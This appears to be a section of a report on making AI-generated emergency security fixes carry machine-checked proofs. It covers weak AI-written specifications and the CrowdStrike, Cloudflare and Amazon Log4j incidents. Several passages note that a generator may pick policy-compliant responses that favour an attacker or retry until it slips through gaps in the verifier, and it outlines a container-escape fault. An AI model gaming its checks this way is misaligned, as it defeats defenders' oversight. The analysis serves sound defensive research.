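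A certificate cannot prove that a filter distinguishes users by their intent. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the server receives the same bytes that the owner would have sent. A filter that examines only those bytes must treat the two logins alike, so no proof can show that it blocks the thief and admits the owner. The defender can give the filter more information, such as the time and place of the login, but the proof is then about those signs, not the user's intent.

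A proof doesn't reveal the generator's intent. If ten filter rules all satisfy the policy, a generator under the attacker's control can pick the one that helps the attacker most. The policy limits how much the attacker can gain this way, which is a reason to make its clauses tight.

The formal model usually leaves out effects on people. Locking an account may cut off a nurse from patient records, but the model includes only accounts, not patients. A defender who anticipates this can put the nurse's account on a protected list, so that the verifier can check that the countermeasure doesn't lock it, but the model still omits effects that nobody anticipated.

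### What Rice's theorem rules out

The scheme is compatible with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The argument is short. Suppose that an algorithm could decide, for any program, whether it ever writes outside `buf`. Take a program *Q* that makes no such write, and add one instruction at the end that does. The combined program breaks the rule exactly if *Q* finishes. The algorithm could therefore decide whether *Q* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. (Strictly, Rice's theorem is about a program's results and not its memory accesses, but the same reasoning covers both.)

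This rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program, which is all the generator has to supply. The generator also chooses the program, so it can avoid writing one that is hard to prove safe. Many countermeasures are much simpler than programs in general. A filter rule that checks only a packet's header has no loops and a finite number of cases, so an algorithm can decide any such property of it, at least in principle.

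The theorem implies that, whatever sound proof rules the host adopts, some safe programs will have no proof. If every safe program had one, an algorithm could search through all possible proofs while also running the program on more and more inputs to look for a violation. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so the algorithm could decide whether any given program is safe, which the theorem rules out.

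### Who writes the policy

In Gabbay's design, the policy's author or the system's operator fixes the rule before the agent acts, and each certificate carries an identifier for that rule. Kamran and colleagues let the user choose from a prepared list of safety properties, each described in ordinary language, so nobody has to write logic under pressure. Neither approach ensures that the rule is a good one. Gabbay argues that mathematics alone cannot settle that question, and leaves it to governance and risk management.

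Clauses that don't depend on the attack can be written beforehand, including those on memory safety, confinement, time limits, undo steps and the services to protect. The clause that describes a new attack has to be written after the attack happens. The AI could draft it, and a person could then review only that clause, which may be a few lines long even if the patch runs to thousands.

Under this division of labour, if the AI describes the attack wrongly, the response may fail to stop it, but the clauses that people wrote in advance still limit the damage the response can do. That protection is lost if the AI also writes those clauses during the crisis, so it would be better for the AI not to change them.

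Even a short statement can be hard to review. A hurried reviewer might well approve the true statement "If *n* is at most 128, the routine never writes outside `buf`." But it is also true of the original, vulnerable routine, because the condition on *n* excludes the attack.

Something similar happened in a published verification project. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined proofs about a system that certifies the correct execution of programs for a particular processor design. Two companies had announced proofs covering 62 processor instructions, and Gunton counts 51 with complete and correct ones. The faults in the others include these:

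- **An assumption that excluded the failing inputs.** The theorem about one jump instruction assumed that the sum of two numbers was a multiple of four. The system crashed on some valid inputs for which it was not. A standard test suite exposed the fault, which lay outside what the companies had set out to prove.
- **Assumptions that contradict each other.** After a copying error, the theorem about a comparison instruction required the same field to be both 0 and 1. No input meets both conditions, so the theorem is true but vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing about any real case.
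- **The wrong specification.** The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes described a load of one byte. Their proofs were also unfinished.

A proof checker cannot detect these kinds of faults, because they lie in the statement being proved and not in the reasoning. Specialists made them even without an attack under way. An audit found the contradictory assumptions and the wrong specifications by using an AI agent to list the goal and assumptions of every theorem and compare them with the processor's official description. AI can also help a reviewer find bad statements, including ones that another AI has written.

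### How often AI-written specifications are too weak

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation much like an emergency, in which the code may be wrong and the model isn't told. The study used 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) received each program with its requirement in ordinary language and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. Since every program was faulty, a faithful specification should have made the proof fail.

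| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Faulty programs that passed verification | 33 | 83 | 69 |
| of these, specification followed the faulty code | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| of these, specification was too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications were invalid, described the wrong behaviour or could not be classified. The most important cases for safety are those where the verifier approved a faulty program. For every model, the specification in more than half of these cases described what the faulty code did instead of the required behaviour.

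The figures probably understate what current systems can do. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and judged faithfulness from at most 40 test cases per specification. They could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful.

One remedy is to hide the code from the model that writes the specification, but the verifier can then prove fewer specifications. On 500 correct programs, it could prove only 9% of those that models wrote from the requirement and the function's signature, against 23% of those they wrote from the code alone. One reason is that a model can hardly guess the loop invariants without seeing the code. Proof-carrying code offers a way round this, because the host doesn't have to trust the invariants. One model could write the precondition and postcondition from the requirement, and another could then add invariants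 from the code without being able to change either condition. Wang and colleagues tried a looser form of this, in which the model first reasoned from the requirement but wrote the final specification with the code in view. It made almost no difference until they added rounds of repair, which raised the share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%.

Weak specifications are less of a problem when the code is correct and the task is simple. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 a description and a correct program for each of 164 short tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that were shown to accept all the correct outputs in the tests. None of the 46 was shown to accept a wrong output, but the tests included only ten wrong outputs per task. The most common failure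 was invalid syntax, which a machine detects at once.

The low score of 46 out of 164 partly reflects the difficulty of the proofs. When Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on expert-written specifications, the same model completed the proofs for only 50. A proof can fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover could not find a proof, so such scores are a lower bound on the quality of the specifications.

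A high verification rate can be almost meaningless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, the verifier had confirmed properties such as termination but had proved no general claim about the result. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either, so this is evidence about the verification rate as a measure more than about the model.

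In their own method, every verified component must have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the fully verified programs in one set and 15% in another failed hidden tests. The specifications may have been too weak, or the translation or the tests may have been faulty. Their example of a weak specification is for a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 meets it. Older models often wrote specifications this weak. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that 89% of the assertions Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote were valid code, but only 26% were strong enough to reject faulty variants of the program.

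### Testing a policy before relying on it

A defender can test a policy much as they would test a program. Kamran and colleagues suggest inserting the claim "false" into the code to find contradictory assumptions. If the verifier can prove this claim, the assumptions contradict each other and would let it prove anything.

It is also worth checking that the assumptions allow ordinary inputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification whose precondition excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. In their tests, the specification still accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. This is the same problem as the reject-all patch, but in the specification instead of the code. They wrote the specification by hand and did not measure how often models produce ones like it.

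To find clauses that are too weak, the defender can submit responses that the policy should reject. For the buffer routine, these could be the 64-byte, reject-all and over-reading patches. A policy that only forbids writes outside `buf` would accept all three, so the defender would discover the gaps before an attack. Nair and colleagues found a similar gap in a published benchmark, whose reference specification for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition. The specification constrains the answer only when the base is zero, so it would accept an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3, and testing one such wrong answer would have exposed the error.

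Such tests find only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that telling substantive specifications from trivial ones still depends on experts, which is impractical for collections of thousands. A defender's policy may have only a few dozen clauses, so expert review is practical if done in advance. There is less time to review an attack clause that the AI drafts during the crisis, but it can be tested quickly against recorded traffic. The clause should cover the messages the attacker has already sent and none of the messages from an ordinary day.

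## Three emergency fixes that did harm, and what a certificate would have caught

Deliberately weak patches can expose gaps in a policy, but real incidents are a harder test because whoever writes a weak patch already knows what is wrong with it. In each of the three cases below, a company quickly released a defensive change that caused harm its engineers had not foreseen. No AI wrote the changes, so the cases test what a policy and a checker could have caught.

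### CrowdStrike: a missing twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product whose sensor runs partly inside the Windows kernel. The company releases new versions of the sensor in stages. In 2024 it also sent small data files to all customers without staging. These files specified new patterns of behaviour for the sensor to detect, and an interpreter inside the sensor reads them.

Each pattern matches against a list of input fields. In February 2024, a new sensor version introduced a list for detecting attacks on named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange data. The definitions file specified 21 fields for this list, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This caused no failures at first because the tests and the four patterns released in March and April all had a wildcard in the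 21st field, so the interpreter never looked it up.

On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which compared the 21st field with a specific value. The interpreter fetched the 21st entry of a 20-entry array, treated the result as a memory address and crashed Windows when it tried to read from it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations, so no particular emergency explains why it was not staged.

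CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a bounds check to the interpreter and began releasing such files in stages.

The missing property is memory safety, and in particular the clause on reads that the over-reading patch violated. If *m* is the number of values the sensor supplies, it says:

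For every data file and every field number *i* that the interpreter looks up, 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *m*

Anyone could have put this in a policy beforehand without knowing about named pipes or the attack, but the policy would also have needed the right value of *m*. CrowdStrike already had a program, the Content Validator, that checked each file before release. It took *m* from the definitions file and so allowed a pattern to use field 21. A proof checker whose policy used the same definitions would also have accepted the file. To catch the fault, the proof would have had to cover the sensor's own code, where *m* was 20.

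CrowdStrike's preliminary review also gives trust in the validator's checks as one reason the company put the new patterns into production. A proof checker could encourage the same overconfidence.

### Cloudflare: an old fault behind an emergency switch

Cloudflare passes its customers' web traffic through proxies, servers that filter out attacks before requests reach a website. In the first week of December 2025, a critical flaw became public in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's filter held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for analysis. To protect more customers, engineers began gradually rolling out a one-megabyte limit.

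An internal tool for testing filter rules could not handle the larger size, so the engineers turned it off. For this second change they used a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) gives the following timeline for 5 December in its post-mortem:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers turn off the testing tool |
| 08:48 | The change reaches the whole network |
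| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic flows normally again |

In those 25 minutes, the affected websites returned an error for almost every request. These sites still used the older of Cloudflare's two proxies and had turned on its managed set of filter rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic.

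The fault was many years old. A rule in the proxy can have the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The engineers disabled the test rules with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly turning off a rule that misbehaves. They had used it several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but a later step still looked for its results. In simplified form, that step was:

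```lua
if rule.action == "execute" then
    rule.execute.results = results   -- fails if rule.execute is missing
end
```

A verification condition for this code would require `rule.execute` to exist just before the second line. The test in the first line does not establish that, because a skipped rule still has the action "execute" but has no `rule.execute`, so the condition has no proof. The general property is:

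For every request, every set of rules and every choice of rules to disable, the proxy finishes evaluating the rules without an error

A policy could plausibly have included this. The words "every choice" cover using the killswitch on an "execute" rule, so the policy's author would not have had to think of that case.

The engineers changed one setting. As they intended, this disabled only the test rules, and they could reverse it. A certificate that covered only confinement and reversibility would therefore have passed the verifier. To catch the fault, the proof would have had to cover the old rules module, which is written in Lua, a language that does not check types before a program runs. Proving anything about such a module during an attack would probably take too long.

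However, the property doesn't mention the React flaw, so Cloudflare could have tried to prove it years earlier, and a failed attempt could have led the engineers to the faulty line. Emergency mechanisms are good candidates for advance proof because defenders rely on them when they have the least time to test.

Rejecting the change that day would also have done little harm. According to Cloudflare, the testing tool did not affect customer traffic, so the engineers could presumably have left it running while they looked for another way to turn it off.

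Cloudflare first reversed the change. In *Code Orange* (2025), it then committed to releasing configuration changes in stages and making its systems fall back on safe defaults after an error. By spring 2026, it reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented the outage. But the repair programme caused another outage on 20 February, which began with a change meant to replace a risky manual procedure with a safer automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026).

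### Amazon: a hot patch with too many privileges

In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library for Java, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The lasting remedy was to upgrade the library in every affected application, which could take a long time, so Amazon's engineers wrote a hot patch, a fix that changes a program while it runs. It replaced the vulnerable lookup function with one that always returns the same harmless text. The team spent "days, nights, and the weekend" on it (Nalley, 2021, *Hotpatch for Apache Log4j*).

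Amazon released the hot patch on 12 December. Two days later it released a package that also patched programs inside containers, which isolate applications on the same machine from one another. From 17 December, Amazon's version of Linux installed the package automatically along with Java.

To find out which version of Java a container used, the package ran the container's own program named `java`. It ran this program as root, the most powerful user on the machine, and without the restrictions that normally confine a container. Avrahami (2022) explains in *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation* that an attacker who controlled a container could name their own program `java` and take over the whole machine. This worked even if the container had no Java application.

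Neither Avrahami nor AWS's *Reported Apache Log4j Hotpatch Issues* (2022) reports an attack that used the fault. The harm was that every machine running the package was exposed, and Tenable's *CVE-2021-3100* (2022) rates the fault's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Avrahami credits the hot patch with helping to stop countless attacks on Log4j.

Fixing the package took six months:

- **20 December 2021:** Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identify the fault.
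- **23 December:** Amazon releases its first fixes. Four days later, the researchers report ways round them.
- **19 April 2022:** Amazon releases new fixes, after the researchers have found further problems in a draft. The package now copies the restrictions of the program it is patching, according to AWS's *ALAS2-2022-1773* (2022).
- **May:** Another researcher, justinsteven (2022), reports a remaining fault in the April version.
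- **15–16 June:** Amazon releases a version that fixes it.

The remaining fault was that the package looked up which program a process was running a moment before it looked up which user the process belonged to. NIST's *CVE-2022-33915* (2022) explains that between the two lookups, an attacker's process could replace its own program with one that runs with another user's privileges. The package would then run the original program with those privileges.

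A property that excludes both faults is:

Whenever the package starts a program that it found a process *p* running, the new process has no privilege that *p* lacked while running that program

This is a form of confinement, and a security engineer could well have written such a rule in advance. The hard part is defining "privilege", which on Linux includes the user and group, a set of permissions called capabilities, a filter on requests to the kernel and limits on resources. According to the package's changelog, reproduced by justinsteven, Amazon added several of these restrictions in February 2022 but didn't set the correct user for programs in containers until the end of March. A checker whose policy left out the user could have accepted the February version.

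The words "while running that program" matter just as much. If the rule compared the new process with *p* when the package starts the new process, the timing attack would satisfy the rule, because by then *p* has the other user's privileges. Someone not thinking of this attack could easily have written that weaker version.

Even the stronger rule depends on an accurate model of Linux. Suppose the formal model assumed that nothing else runs between the two lookups. In that model, the package would always find the program and its user in a matching state, so the timing fault could not occur. A checker could then accept a valid proof about the model even though the real package was still vulnerable.

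The proof would also have had to cover the script that installed the fix and the way Linux handles processes. A certificate for the new lookup function would have been much easier to produce, since the function only returns fixed text, but it would not have caught either fault.

### What a proof would have had to cover

CrowdStrike's new data file referred to a field that the existing sensor did not supply. Cloudflare's change was harmless in itself but triggered a dormant fault in old code. Amazon's fix for Log4j worked, but the program that installed it had too many privileges.

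| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Field lookups stay inside the array | Disabling rules never causes an error | Started programs gain no privileges |
| Plausible in a policy beforehand? | Yes | Yes, in general form | Yes, but a complete list of privileges is hard to write |
| What the proof must cover | The sensor's code | The old rules module | The installing script and Linux processes |
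| Would staged release have sufficed? | Yes, to limit the damage | Yes, to limit the damage | No |
| Would a typed language have sufficed? | Not by itself | Yes, for this fault | No |

None of the three properties describes an attack. People could have written all of them beforehand, which supports the scheme's central assumption that much of the policy can be ready before an emergency. Knowing the fault makes it easier to see which property matters, but the first two are general enough that a careful author might have included them anyway.

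In each case, though, a certificate that covered only the most obvious part of the change could have passed. The policy therefore has to constrain how the whole system behaves after the change. This makes proofs much harder, because they must cover old code written without proofs in mind. The defender can do some of that work in advance, for instance by proving once that the interpreter is memory-safe for every possible data file. A new file would then need no memory-safety proof of its own.

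The two outages also show that a defender should not exempt changes to data and settings from checking. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both released software in stages but let these smaller changes skip the staged release. A data file can crash a machine just as a program can if an interpreter acts on it.

### Cheaper measures

Staged release would have limited the damage in both outages. CrowdStrike's file crashed a machine the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, so a small test group would probably have revealed the fault quickly. Cloudflare's change caused errors at once, but the first group would have revealed them only if it included sites with the affected combination of proxy and rules. Staging would not have exposed Amazon's fault, because a machine with the faulty package runs normally until someone attacks it.

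A typed language would have prevented Cloudflare's December outage. The error did not occur in the company's newer proxy, which was written in Rust, a language with strict type checking. But that proxy had failed less than three weeks earlier, on 18 November, after a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the Rust code halted instead of handling the error. Hackaday's *How One Uncaught Rust Exception Took Out Cloudflare* (2025) reports that the older proxy handled the same file without trouble. Rust's type checker allows code to halt on an error, but a proof that the proxy never halts this way would have excluded the November fault too.

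For CrowdStrike, even simpler checks would have been enough. Testing with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault before release, as would comparing the two field counts when building the sensor. CrowdStrike's engineers developed such a comparison check on the day of the outage.

Amazon's engineers could have used an established container runtime to start programs inside containers. Avrahami recommends such runtimes because many people have already examined them, though they have had faults of their own. Nalley also describes loading the fix when a Java application starts, which doesn't need a privileged program to reach into containers but does require restarting each application.

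A certificate adds more for a fault like Amazon's, which normal operation does not reveal, than for the two outages. But if Amazon had withheld the hot patch until someone could prove it safe, many servers would have stayed open to the Log4j attack in the meantime. Under the scheme, the defender would have needed a narrower fallback for that period, such as loading the fix at startup wherever a restart was possible.

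## How an AI drafts a response together with its proof

Amazon's engineers spent days on their Log4j hot patch without having to prove anything about it. In this scheme, the generator must supply both a patch and a proof during the attack. Language models can now do this for some real software, but finding the proof may take hours or days.

### The drafting loop

The generator starts from the safety policy and the defender's information about the incident, such as crash reports, logs and samples of the attacker's traffic. It proposes a change, writes an invariant for each loop and tries to prove the verification condition. If part of the proof fails, it uses the error to repair the change or the proof and tries again. It can do all this on its own machines with a copy of the checker, so the defender only needs to see the final draft.

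For the buffer routine, under a policy that covers reads as well as writes, the loop might run as follows:

1. The generator adds the test `n > 128` and states the invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *n* ≤ 128. As before, it cannot prove that the read is safe, because *i* = 10, *n* = 100 and *len* = 10 satisfy the assumptions but break *i* < *len*. It sends the routine a ten-byte message with *n* = 100, and the routine reads past the end. The patch is wrong.
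2. The generator adds the test `n > len` but leaves the invariant unchanged. The proof fails at the same place, with the same values. This time, however, the routine refuses the test message. The patch is right, but the invariant is too weak because it omits *n* ≤ *len*.
3. The generator adds *n* ≤ *len* to the invariant. The proof succeeds, and the generator sends everything to the defender.

Steps 1 and 2 produce the same error, although only the patch in step 1 is unsafe, so a failed proof doesn't show whether the response is bad or the proof is merely missing. Running the suspect values on a test copy resolves this only if the routine breaks the rule. Otherwise, the test shows only that one message is harmless. The prover may also have run out of time, or the claim may be true but unprovable under the host's rules. A defender may have to discard a good patch because its proof wasn't ready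 in time.

The hardest part of the loop used to be finding the invariants. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, had language models guess them and a checker test the guesses. Wrong guesses cost little, because a simple procedure can weed them out. Suppose the generator guesses six statements for the repaired copy loop:

0 ≤ *i*,  *i* ≤ *n*,  *n* ≤ 128,  *n* ≤ *len*,  *i* < *n*,  *i* ≤ 64

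The procedure discards any statement that is false when the loop starts, which removes *i* < *n*, because *n* may be 0. It also discards any statement that another pass through the loop can make false, which removes *i* ≤ 64. It then tests the remaining statements again, since some may have depended on a discarded one. Each round of testing removes at least one statement or ends the procedure, so six statements need at most six rounds. In this example, the four remaining statements are exactly the invariant that the proof needs.

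Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes dafny-annotator, a similar tool for the Dafny language. It combines a language model with a search procedure to add missing invariants and other hints for the verifier.

### Why failed attempts do little harm

Suppose a test suite wrongly passes one faulty patch in 20. If the generator submits 50 faulty patches and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With a sound checker, repeated attempts don't increase the risk. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models for this reason.

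Researchers led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with Google to build Baldur, an early system of this kind. It wrote a whole proof at once. If the theorem prover found an error, the model received the failed proof and information about the error, then tried again. Baldur and another tool, Thor, together reached a success rate of nearly 66%, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024).

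Retries are safe only with respect to the claims in the policy. A generator that keeps trying until a response passes the verifier is in effect also searching for gaps in the policy, so the clause on preserving service matters more as the defender allows more attempts.

A clear policy also helps the generator find mistakes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 old bugs in four software projects. Each bug broke a rule that the code was supposed to follow, and Claude Mythos 5 had to find an input that triggered the bug. In one method, it wrote informal correctness proofs, which are prose arguments that no machine checks. In another, it reviewed the code as an agent.

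| Bugs found, out of 21 | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |

The difference is large, but the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated. A defender's policy would contain dozens of clauses, with no indication of which one a draft breaks. Some of the newer Claude models had also memorised most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024, which may have raised the scores in both columns.

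### AI patches without proofs

For 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The affected software included Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim, and each complete fix required changes in several places. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch. The other 6,080 turned out as follows:

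| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a clean fix in more than 67% of cases. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompts contained only vetted, correct guidance, and fell to 15% when they contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Early reports of an incident are often wrong about the cause, so a defender in the first hours may see a rate closer to 15%. But even with correct guidance, more than two-thirds of the patches were flawed, so a lack of information was not the models' main difficulty.

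Some of the patches that changed unrelated behaviour rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, as the 64-byte patch does. A clause on preserving service would exclude these patches. Of the patches that closed the vulnerability, more than a third were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left it in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could get input to a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one. Such a patch would satisfy a policy that defines the attack by the messages seen so far. If the policy defines the attack by its effect, the generator has to prove that no input can misuse the component.

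Drafting a patch and validating it automatically cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If each draft had an independent 26% chance of being clean, ten drafts would cost less than $30 and have a 95% chance of including at least one clean patch. But the rate varied considerably between vulnerabilities, so all ten might fail for a hard one. The defender would also have to identify the clean patch. 1Password notes that its figures exclude the cost of confirming that a patch closes the hole and preserves the intended behaviour, though a certificate could replace much of that checking.

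The researchers used default tools and cost limits, and they acknowledge feedback that these constraints may have limited the models' performance. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

Running a patch does not always expose its flaws. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Team Atlanta, a research group that took part in the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, tested coding agents on 63 vulnerabilities. The team separately categorised patches that compile, pass the tests and survive a replay of the original crash, but still don't correctly fix the vulnerability. People had to find these by hand, which took so much effort that the team ran each configuration only once. In an earlier study of the same vulnerabilities, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, correctly fixed 33 of the 63. The team reports steady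 progress since then.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The work closest to the drafting loop is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

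A fuzz test calls a library at a particular entry point. It already implies a claim, namely that no input should make the library crash there. Claude turned such tests into formal specifications and then wrote proofs for 239 entry points. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it, the property is roughly:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

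An assertion is a condition that programmers write into code because they expect it always to hold. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V processors, so they hold even if the compiler made a mistake. Rocq, an established proof assistant, checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length, an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. For comparison, people wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel. Line count is a crude measure, since proofs about machine code are long and there is little reason for a model to keep them short, but nobody could have reviewed these proofs by reading them.

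The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which tests had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives several examples:

- A counter could drop below its minimum during decompression, which could lead to a write outside the permitted memory.
- A fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.
- Some sequences of file operations led to a read outside the permitted range.

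Claude repaired bugs it found and then proved the property for the repaired code. A generator in this scheme has to do almost the same thing, but during an attack.

However, an image decoder that refuses every image would also satisfy the no-crash property, so before deploying such repairs, a defender would still need evidence that the repaired software does what its users need.

The proofs also assume a model of Linux, and they cover only programs that are single-threaded, meaning they carry out one sequence of instructions at a time, and that have all their library code built into one file. Most servers run multi-threaded programs on other kinds of processor, so the proofs don't directly apply to the software that a defender would need to patch. Anthropic itself warns, according to RBC-Ukraine, that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties,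 inputs and assumptions in the proof.

Experience elsewhere supports the warning. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, described a case in which millions of dollars were spent on formal verification and his company's tests still found faults in the code. Wilson sells an alternative to proofs, but the result is unsurprising if the faults lay outside what the proofs covered.

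### How long it takes to find a proof

Until recently, proofs about software of any size took years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a verified C compiler, and about 20 for seL4. AI has shortened this drastically, although the projects differ too much for an exact comparison:

| What was proved | Who found the proof | Time |
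|---|---|---|
| Safety of small packet filters (1996) | Simple automatic prover | 5 to 10 seconds |
| CompCert compiler | People | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 kernel | People | About 20 person-years |
| A compiler proof of 7,800 lines | AI agent | About 4 days |
| Properties of Signal's messaging protocol | AI-based tool | Half a day |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days |

The Signal result is the most encouraging for a defender. Inc. Russia reports that the work cost less than $500, whereas a similar task previously took three specialists five months. Fermat's Last Theorem is a far larger problem than any patch, but it suggests how long a model can keep working. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely on its own and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines.

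In these projects the model often had help that it would lack in an emergency, when a new patch has no paper to follow and the experts are busy. Mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem decades before Claude formalised it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude wrote proofs about a cryptographic protocol largely autonomously, but under human supervision and with a paper to follow. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier version of Claude Code completed many complex steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

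Even half a day is too long in a fast attack. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first intrusion in under four hours. The start-ups Metz describes in *Cyber Defence* are aiming for hours or days. Metz also points out that training AI to verify code is harder than training it for mathematics, because software is messier.

Running many copies of the generator at once can save time. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of finding a proof within an hour, the chance that at least one of 30 copies succeeds is 96%. The gain will be smaller in practice, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck at the same point. The copies can instead divide the work if the proof splits into intermediate theorems that don't depend on one another.

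The time available to the generator depends largely on the fallback. If an operator can take a vulnerable page offline until tomorrow, the generator can spend half a day searching for a proof. A hospital that can do without its patient records for only ten minutes needs a response whose proof is nearly finished before the attack begins.

### Templates proved in advance

A template is a response with blanks in it, together with a theorem about every permitted way of filling them:

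For every parameter *p*, if *C*(*p*) holds, then the response *T*(*p*) obeys the policy

The defender has a proof of this theorem before any emergency. When an attack comes, the generator chooses *p* and has to prove only the condition *C*(*p*), which can be very simple.

Suppose the template for the buffer routine is `if (n > L || n > len) return -1;`, with the limit *L* left blank. The routine is memory-safe if *L* is at most 128. It accepts every permitted message if *L* is at least 128. The proof about the loop is already finished, so the checker only has to compare *L* with 128. Other templates could serve in many different incidents:

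| Template | Parameters | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from address *a* for *t* minutes | *a*, *t* | *a* is not on the protected list and *t* is within the limit |
| Lock account *u* | *u* | *u* is on the list of compromised accounts and is not a protected administrator |
| Refuse messages to service *s* that are longer than *L* bytes | *s*, *L* | *L* is at least the length of the longest message that *s* must accept |

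These conditions need no proof search, so a generator could complete a certificate in well under a second. A proof that CrowdStrike's interpreter is memory-safe for every data file would work the same way, with the data file as the parameter.

Templates also let people do the hardest proofs without time pressure. The Log4j hot patch replaced a function with one that returns fixed text, and the same kind of replacement could stop other attacks. Amazon's mistakes were in the program that installed the patch. With a template for replacing functions, Amazon's engineers could have examined the installer's privileges long before the attack, and the emergency proof would have covered only the new function.

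The drawback of templates is that somebody has to foresee the kind of response an attack will require. A template for blocking an address doesn't help if the attacker uses thousands of ordinary customers' computers. Templates also leave less for a capable AI to contribute, although choosing the right template and parameters quickly is still valuable.

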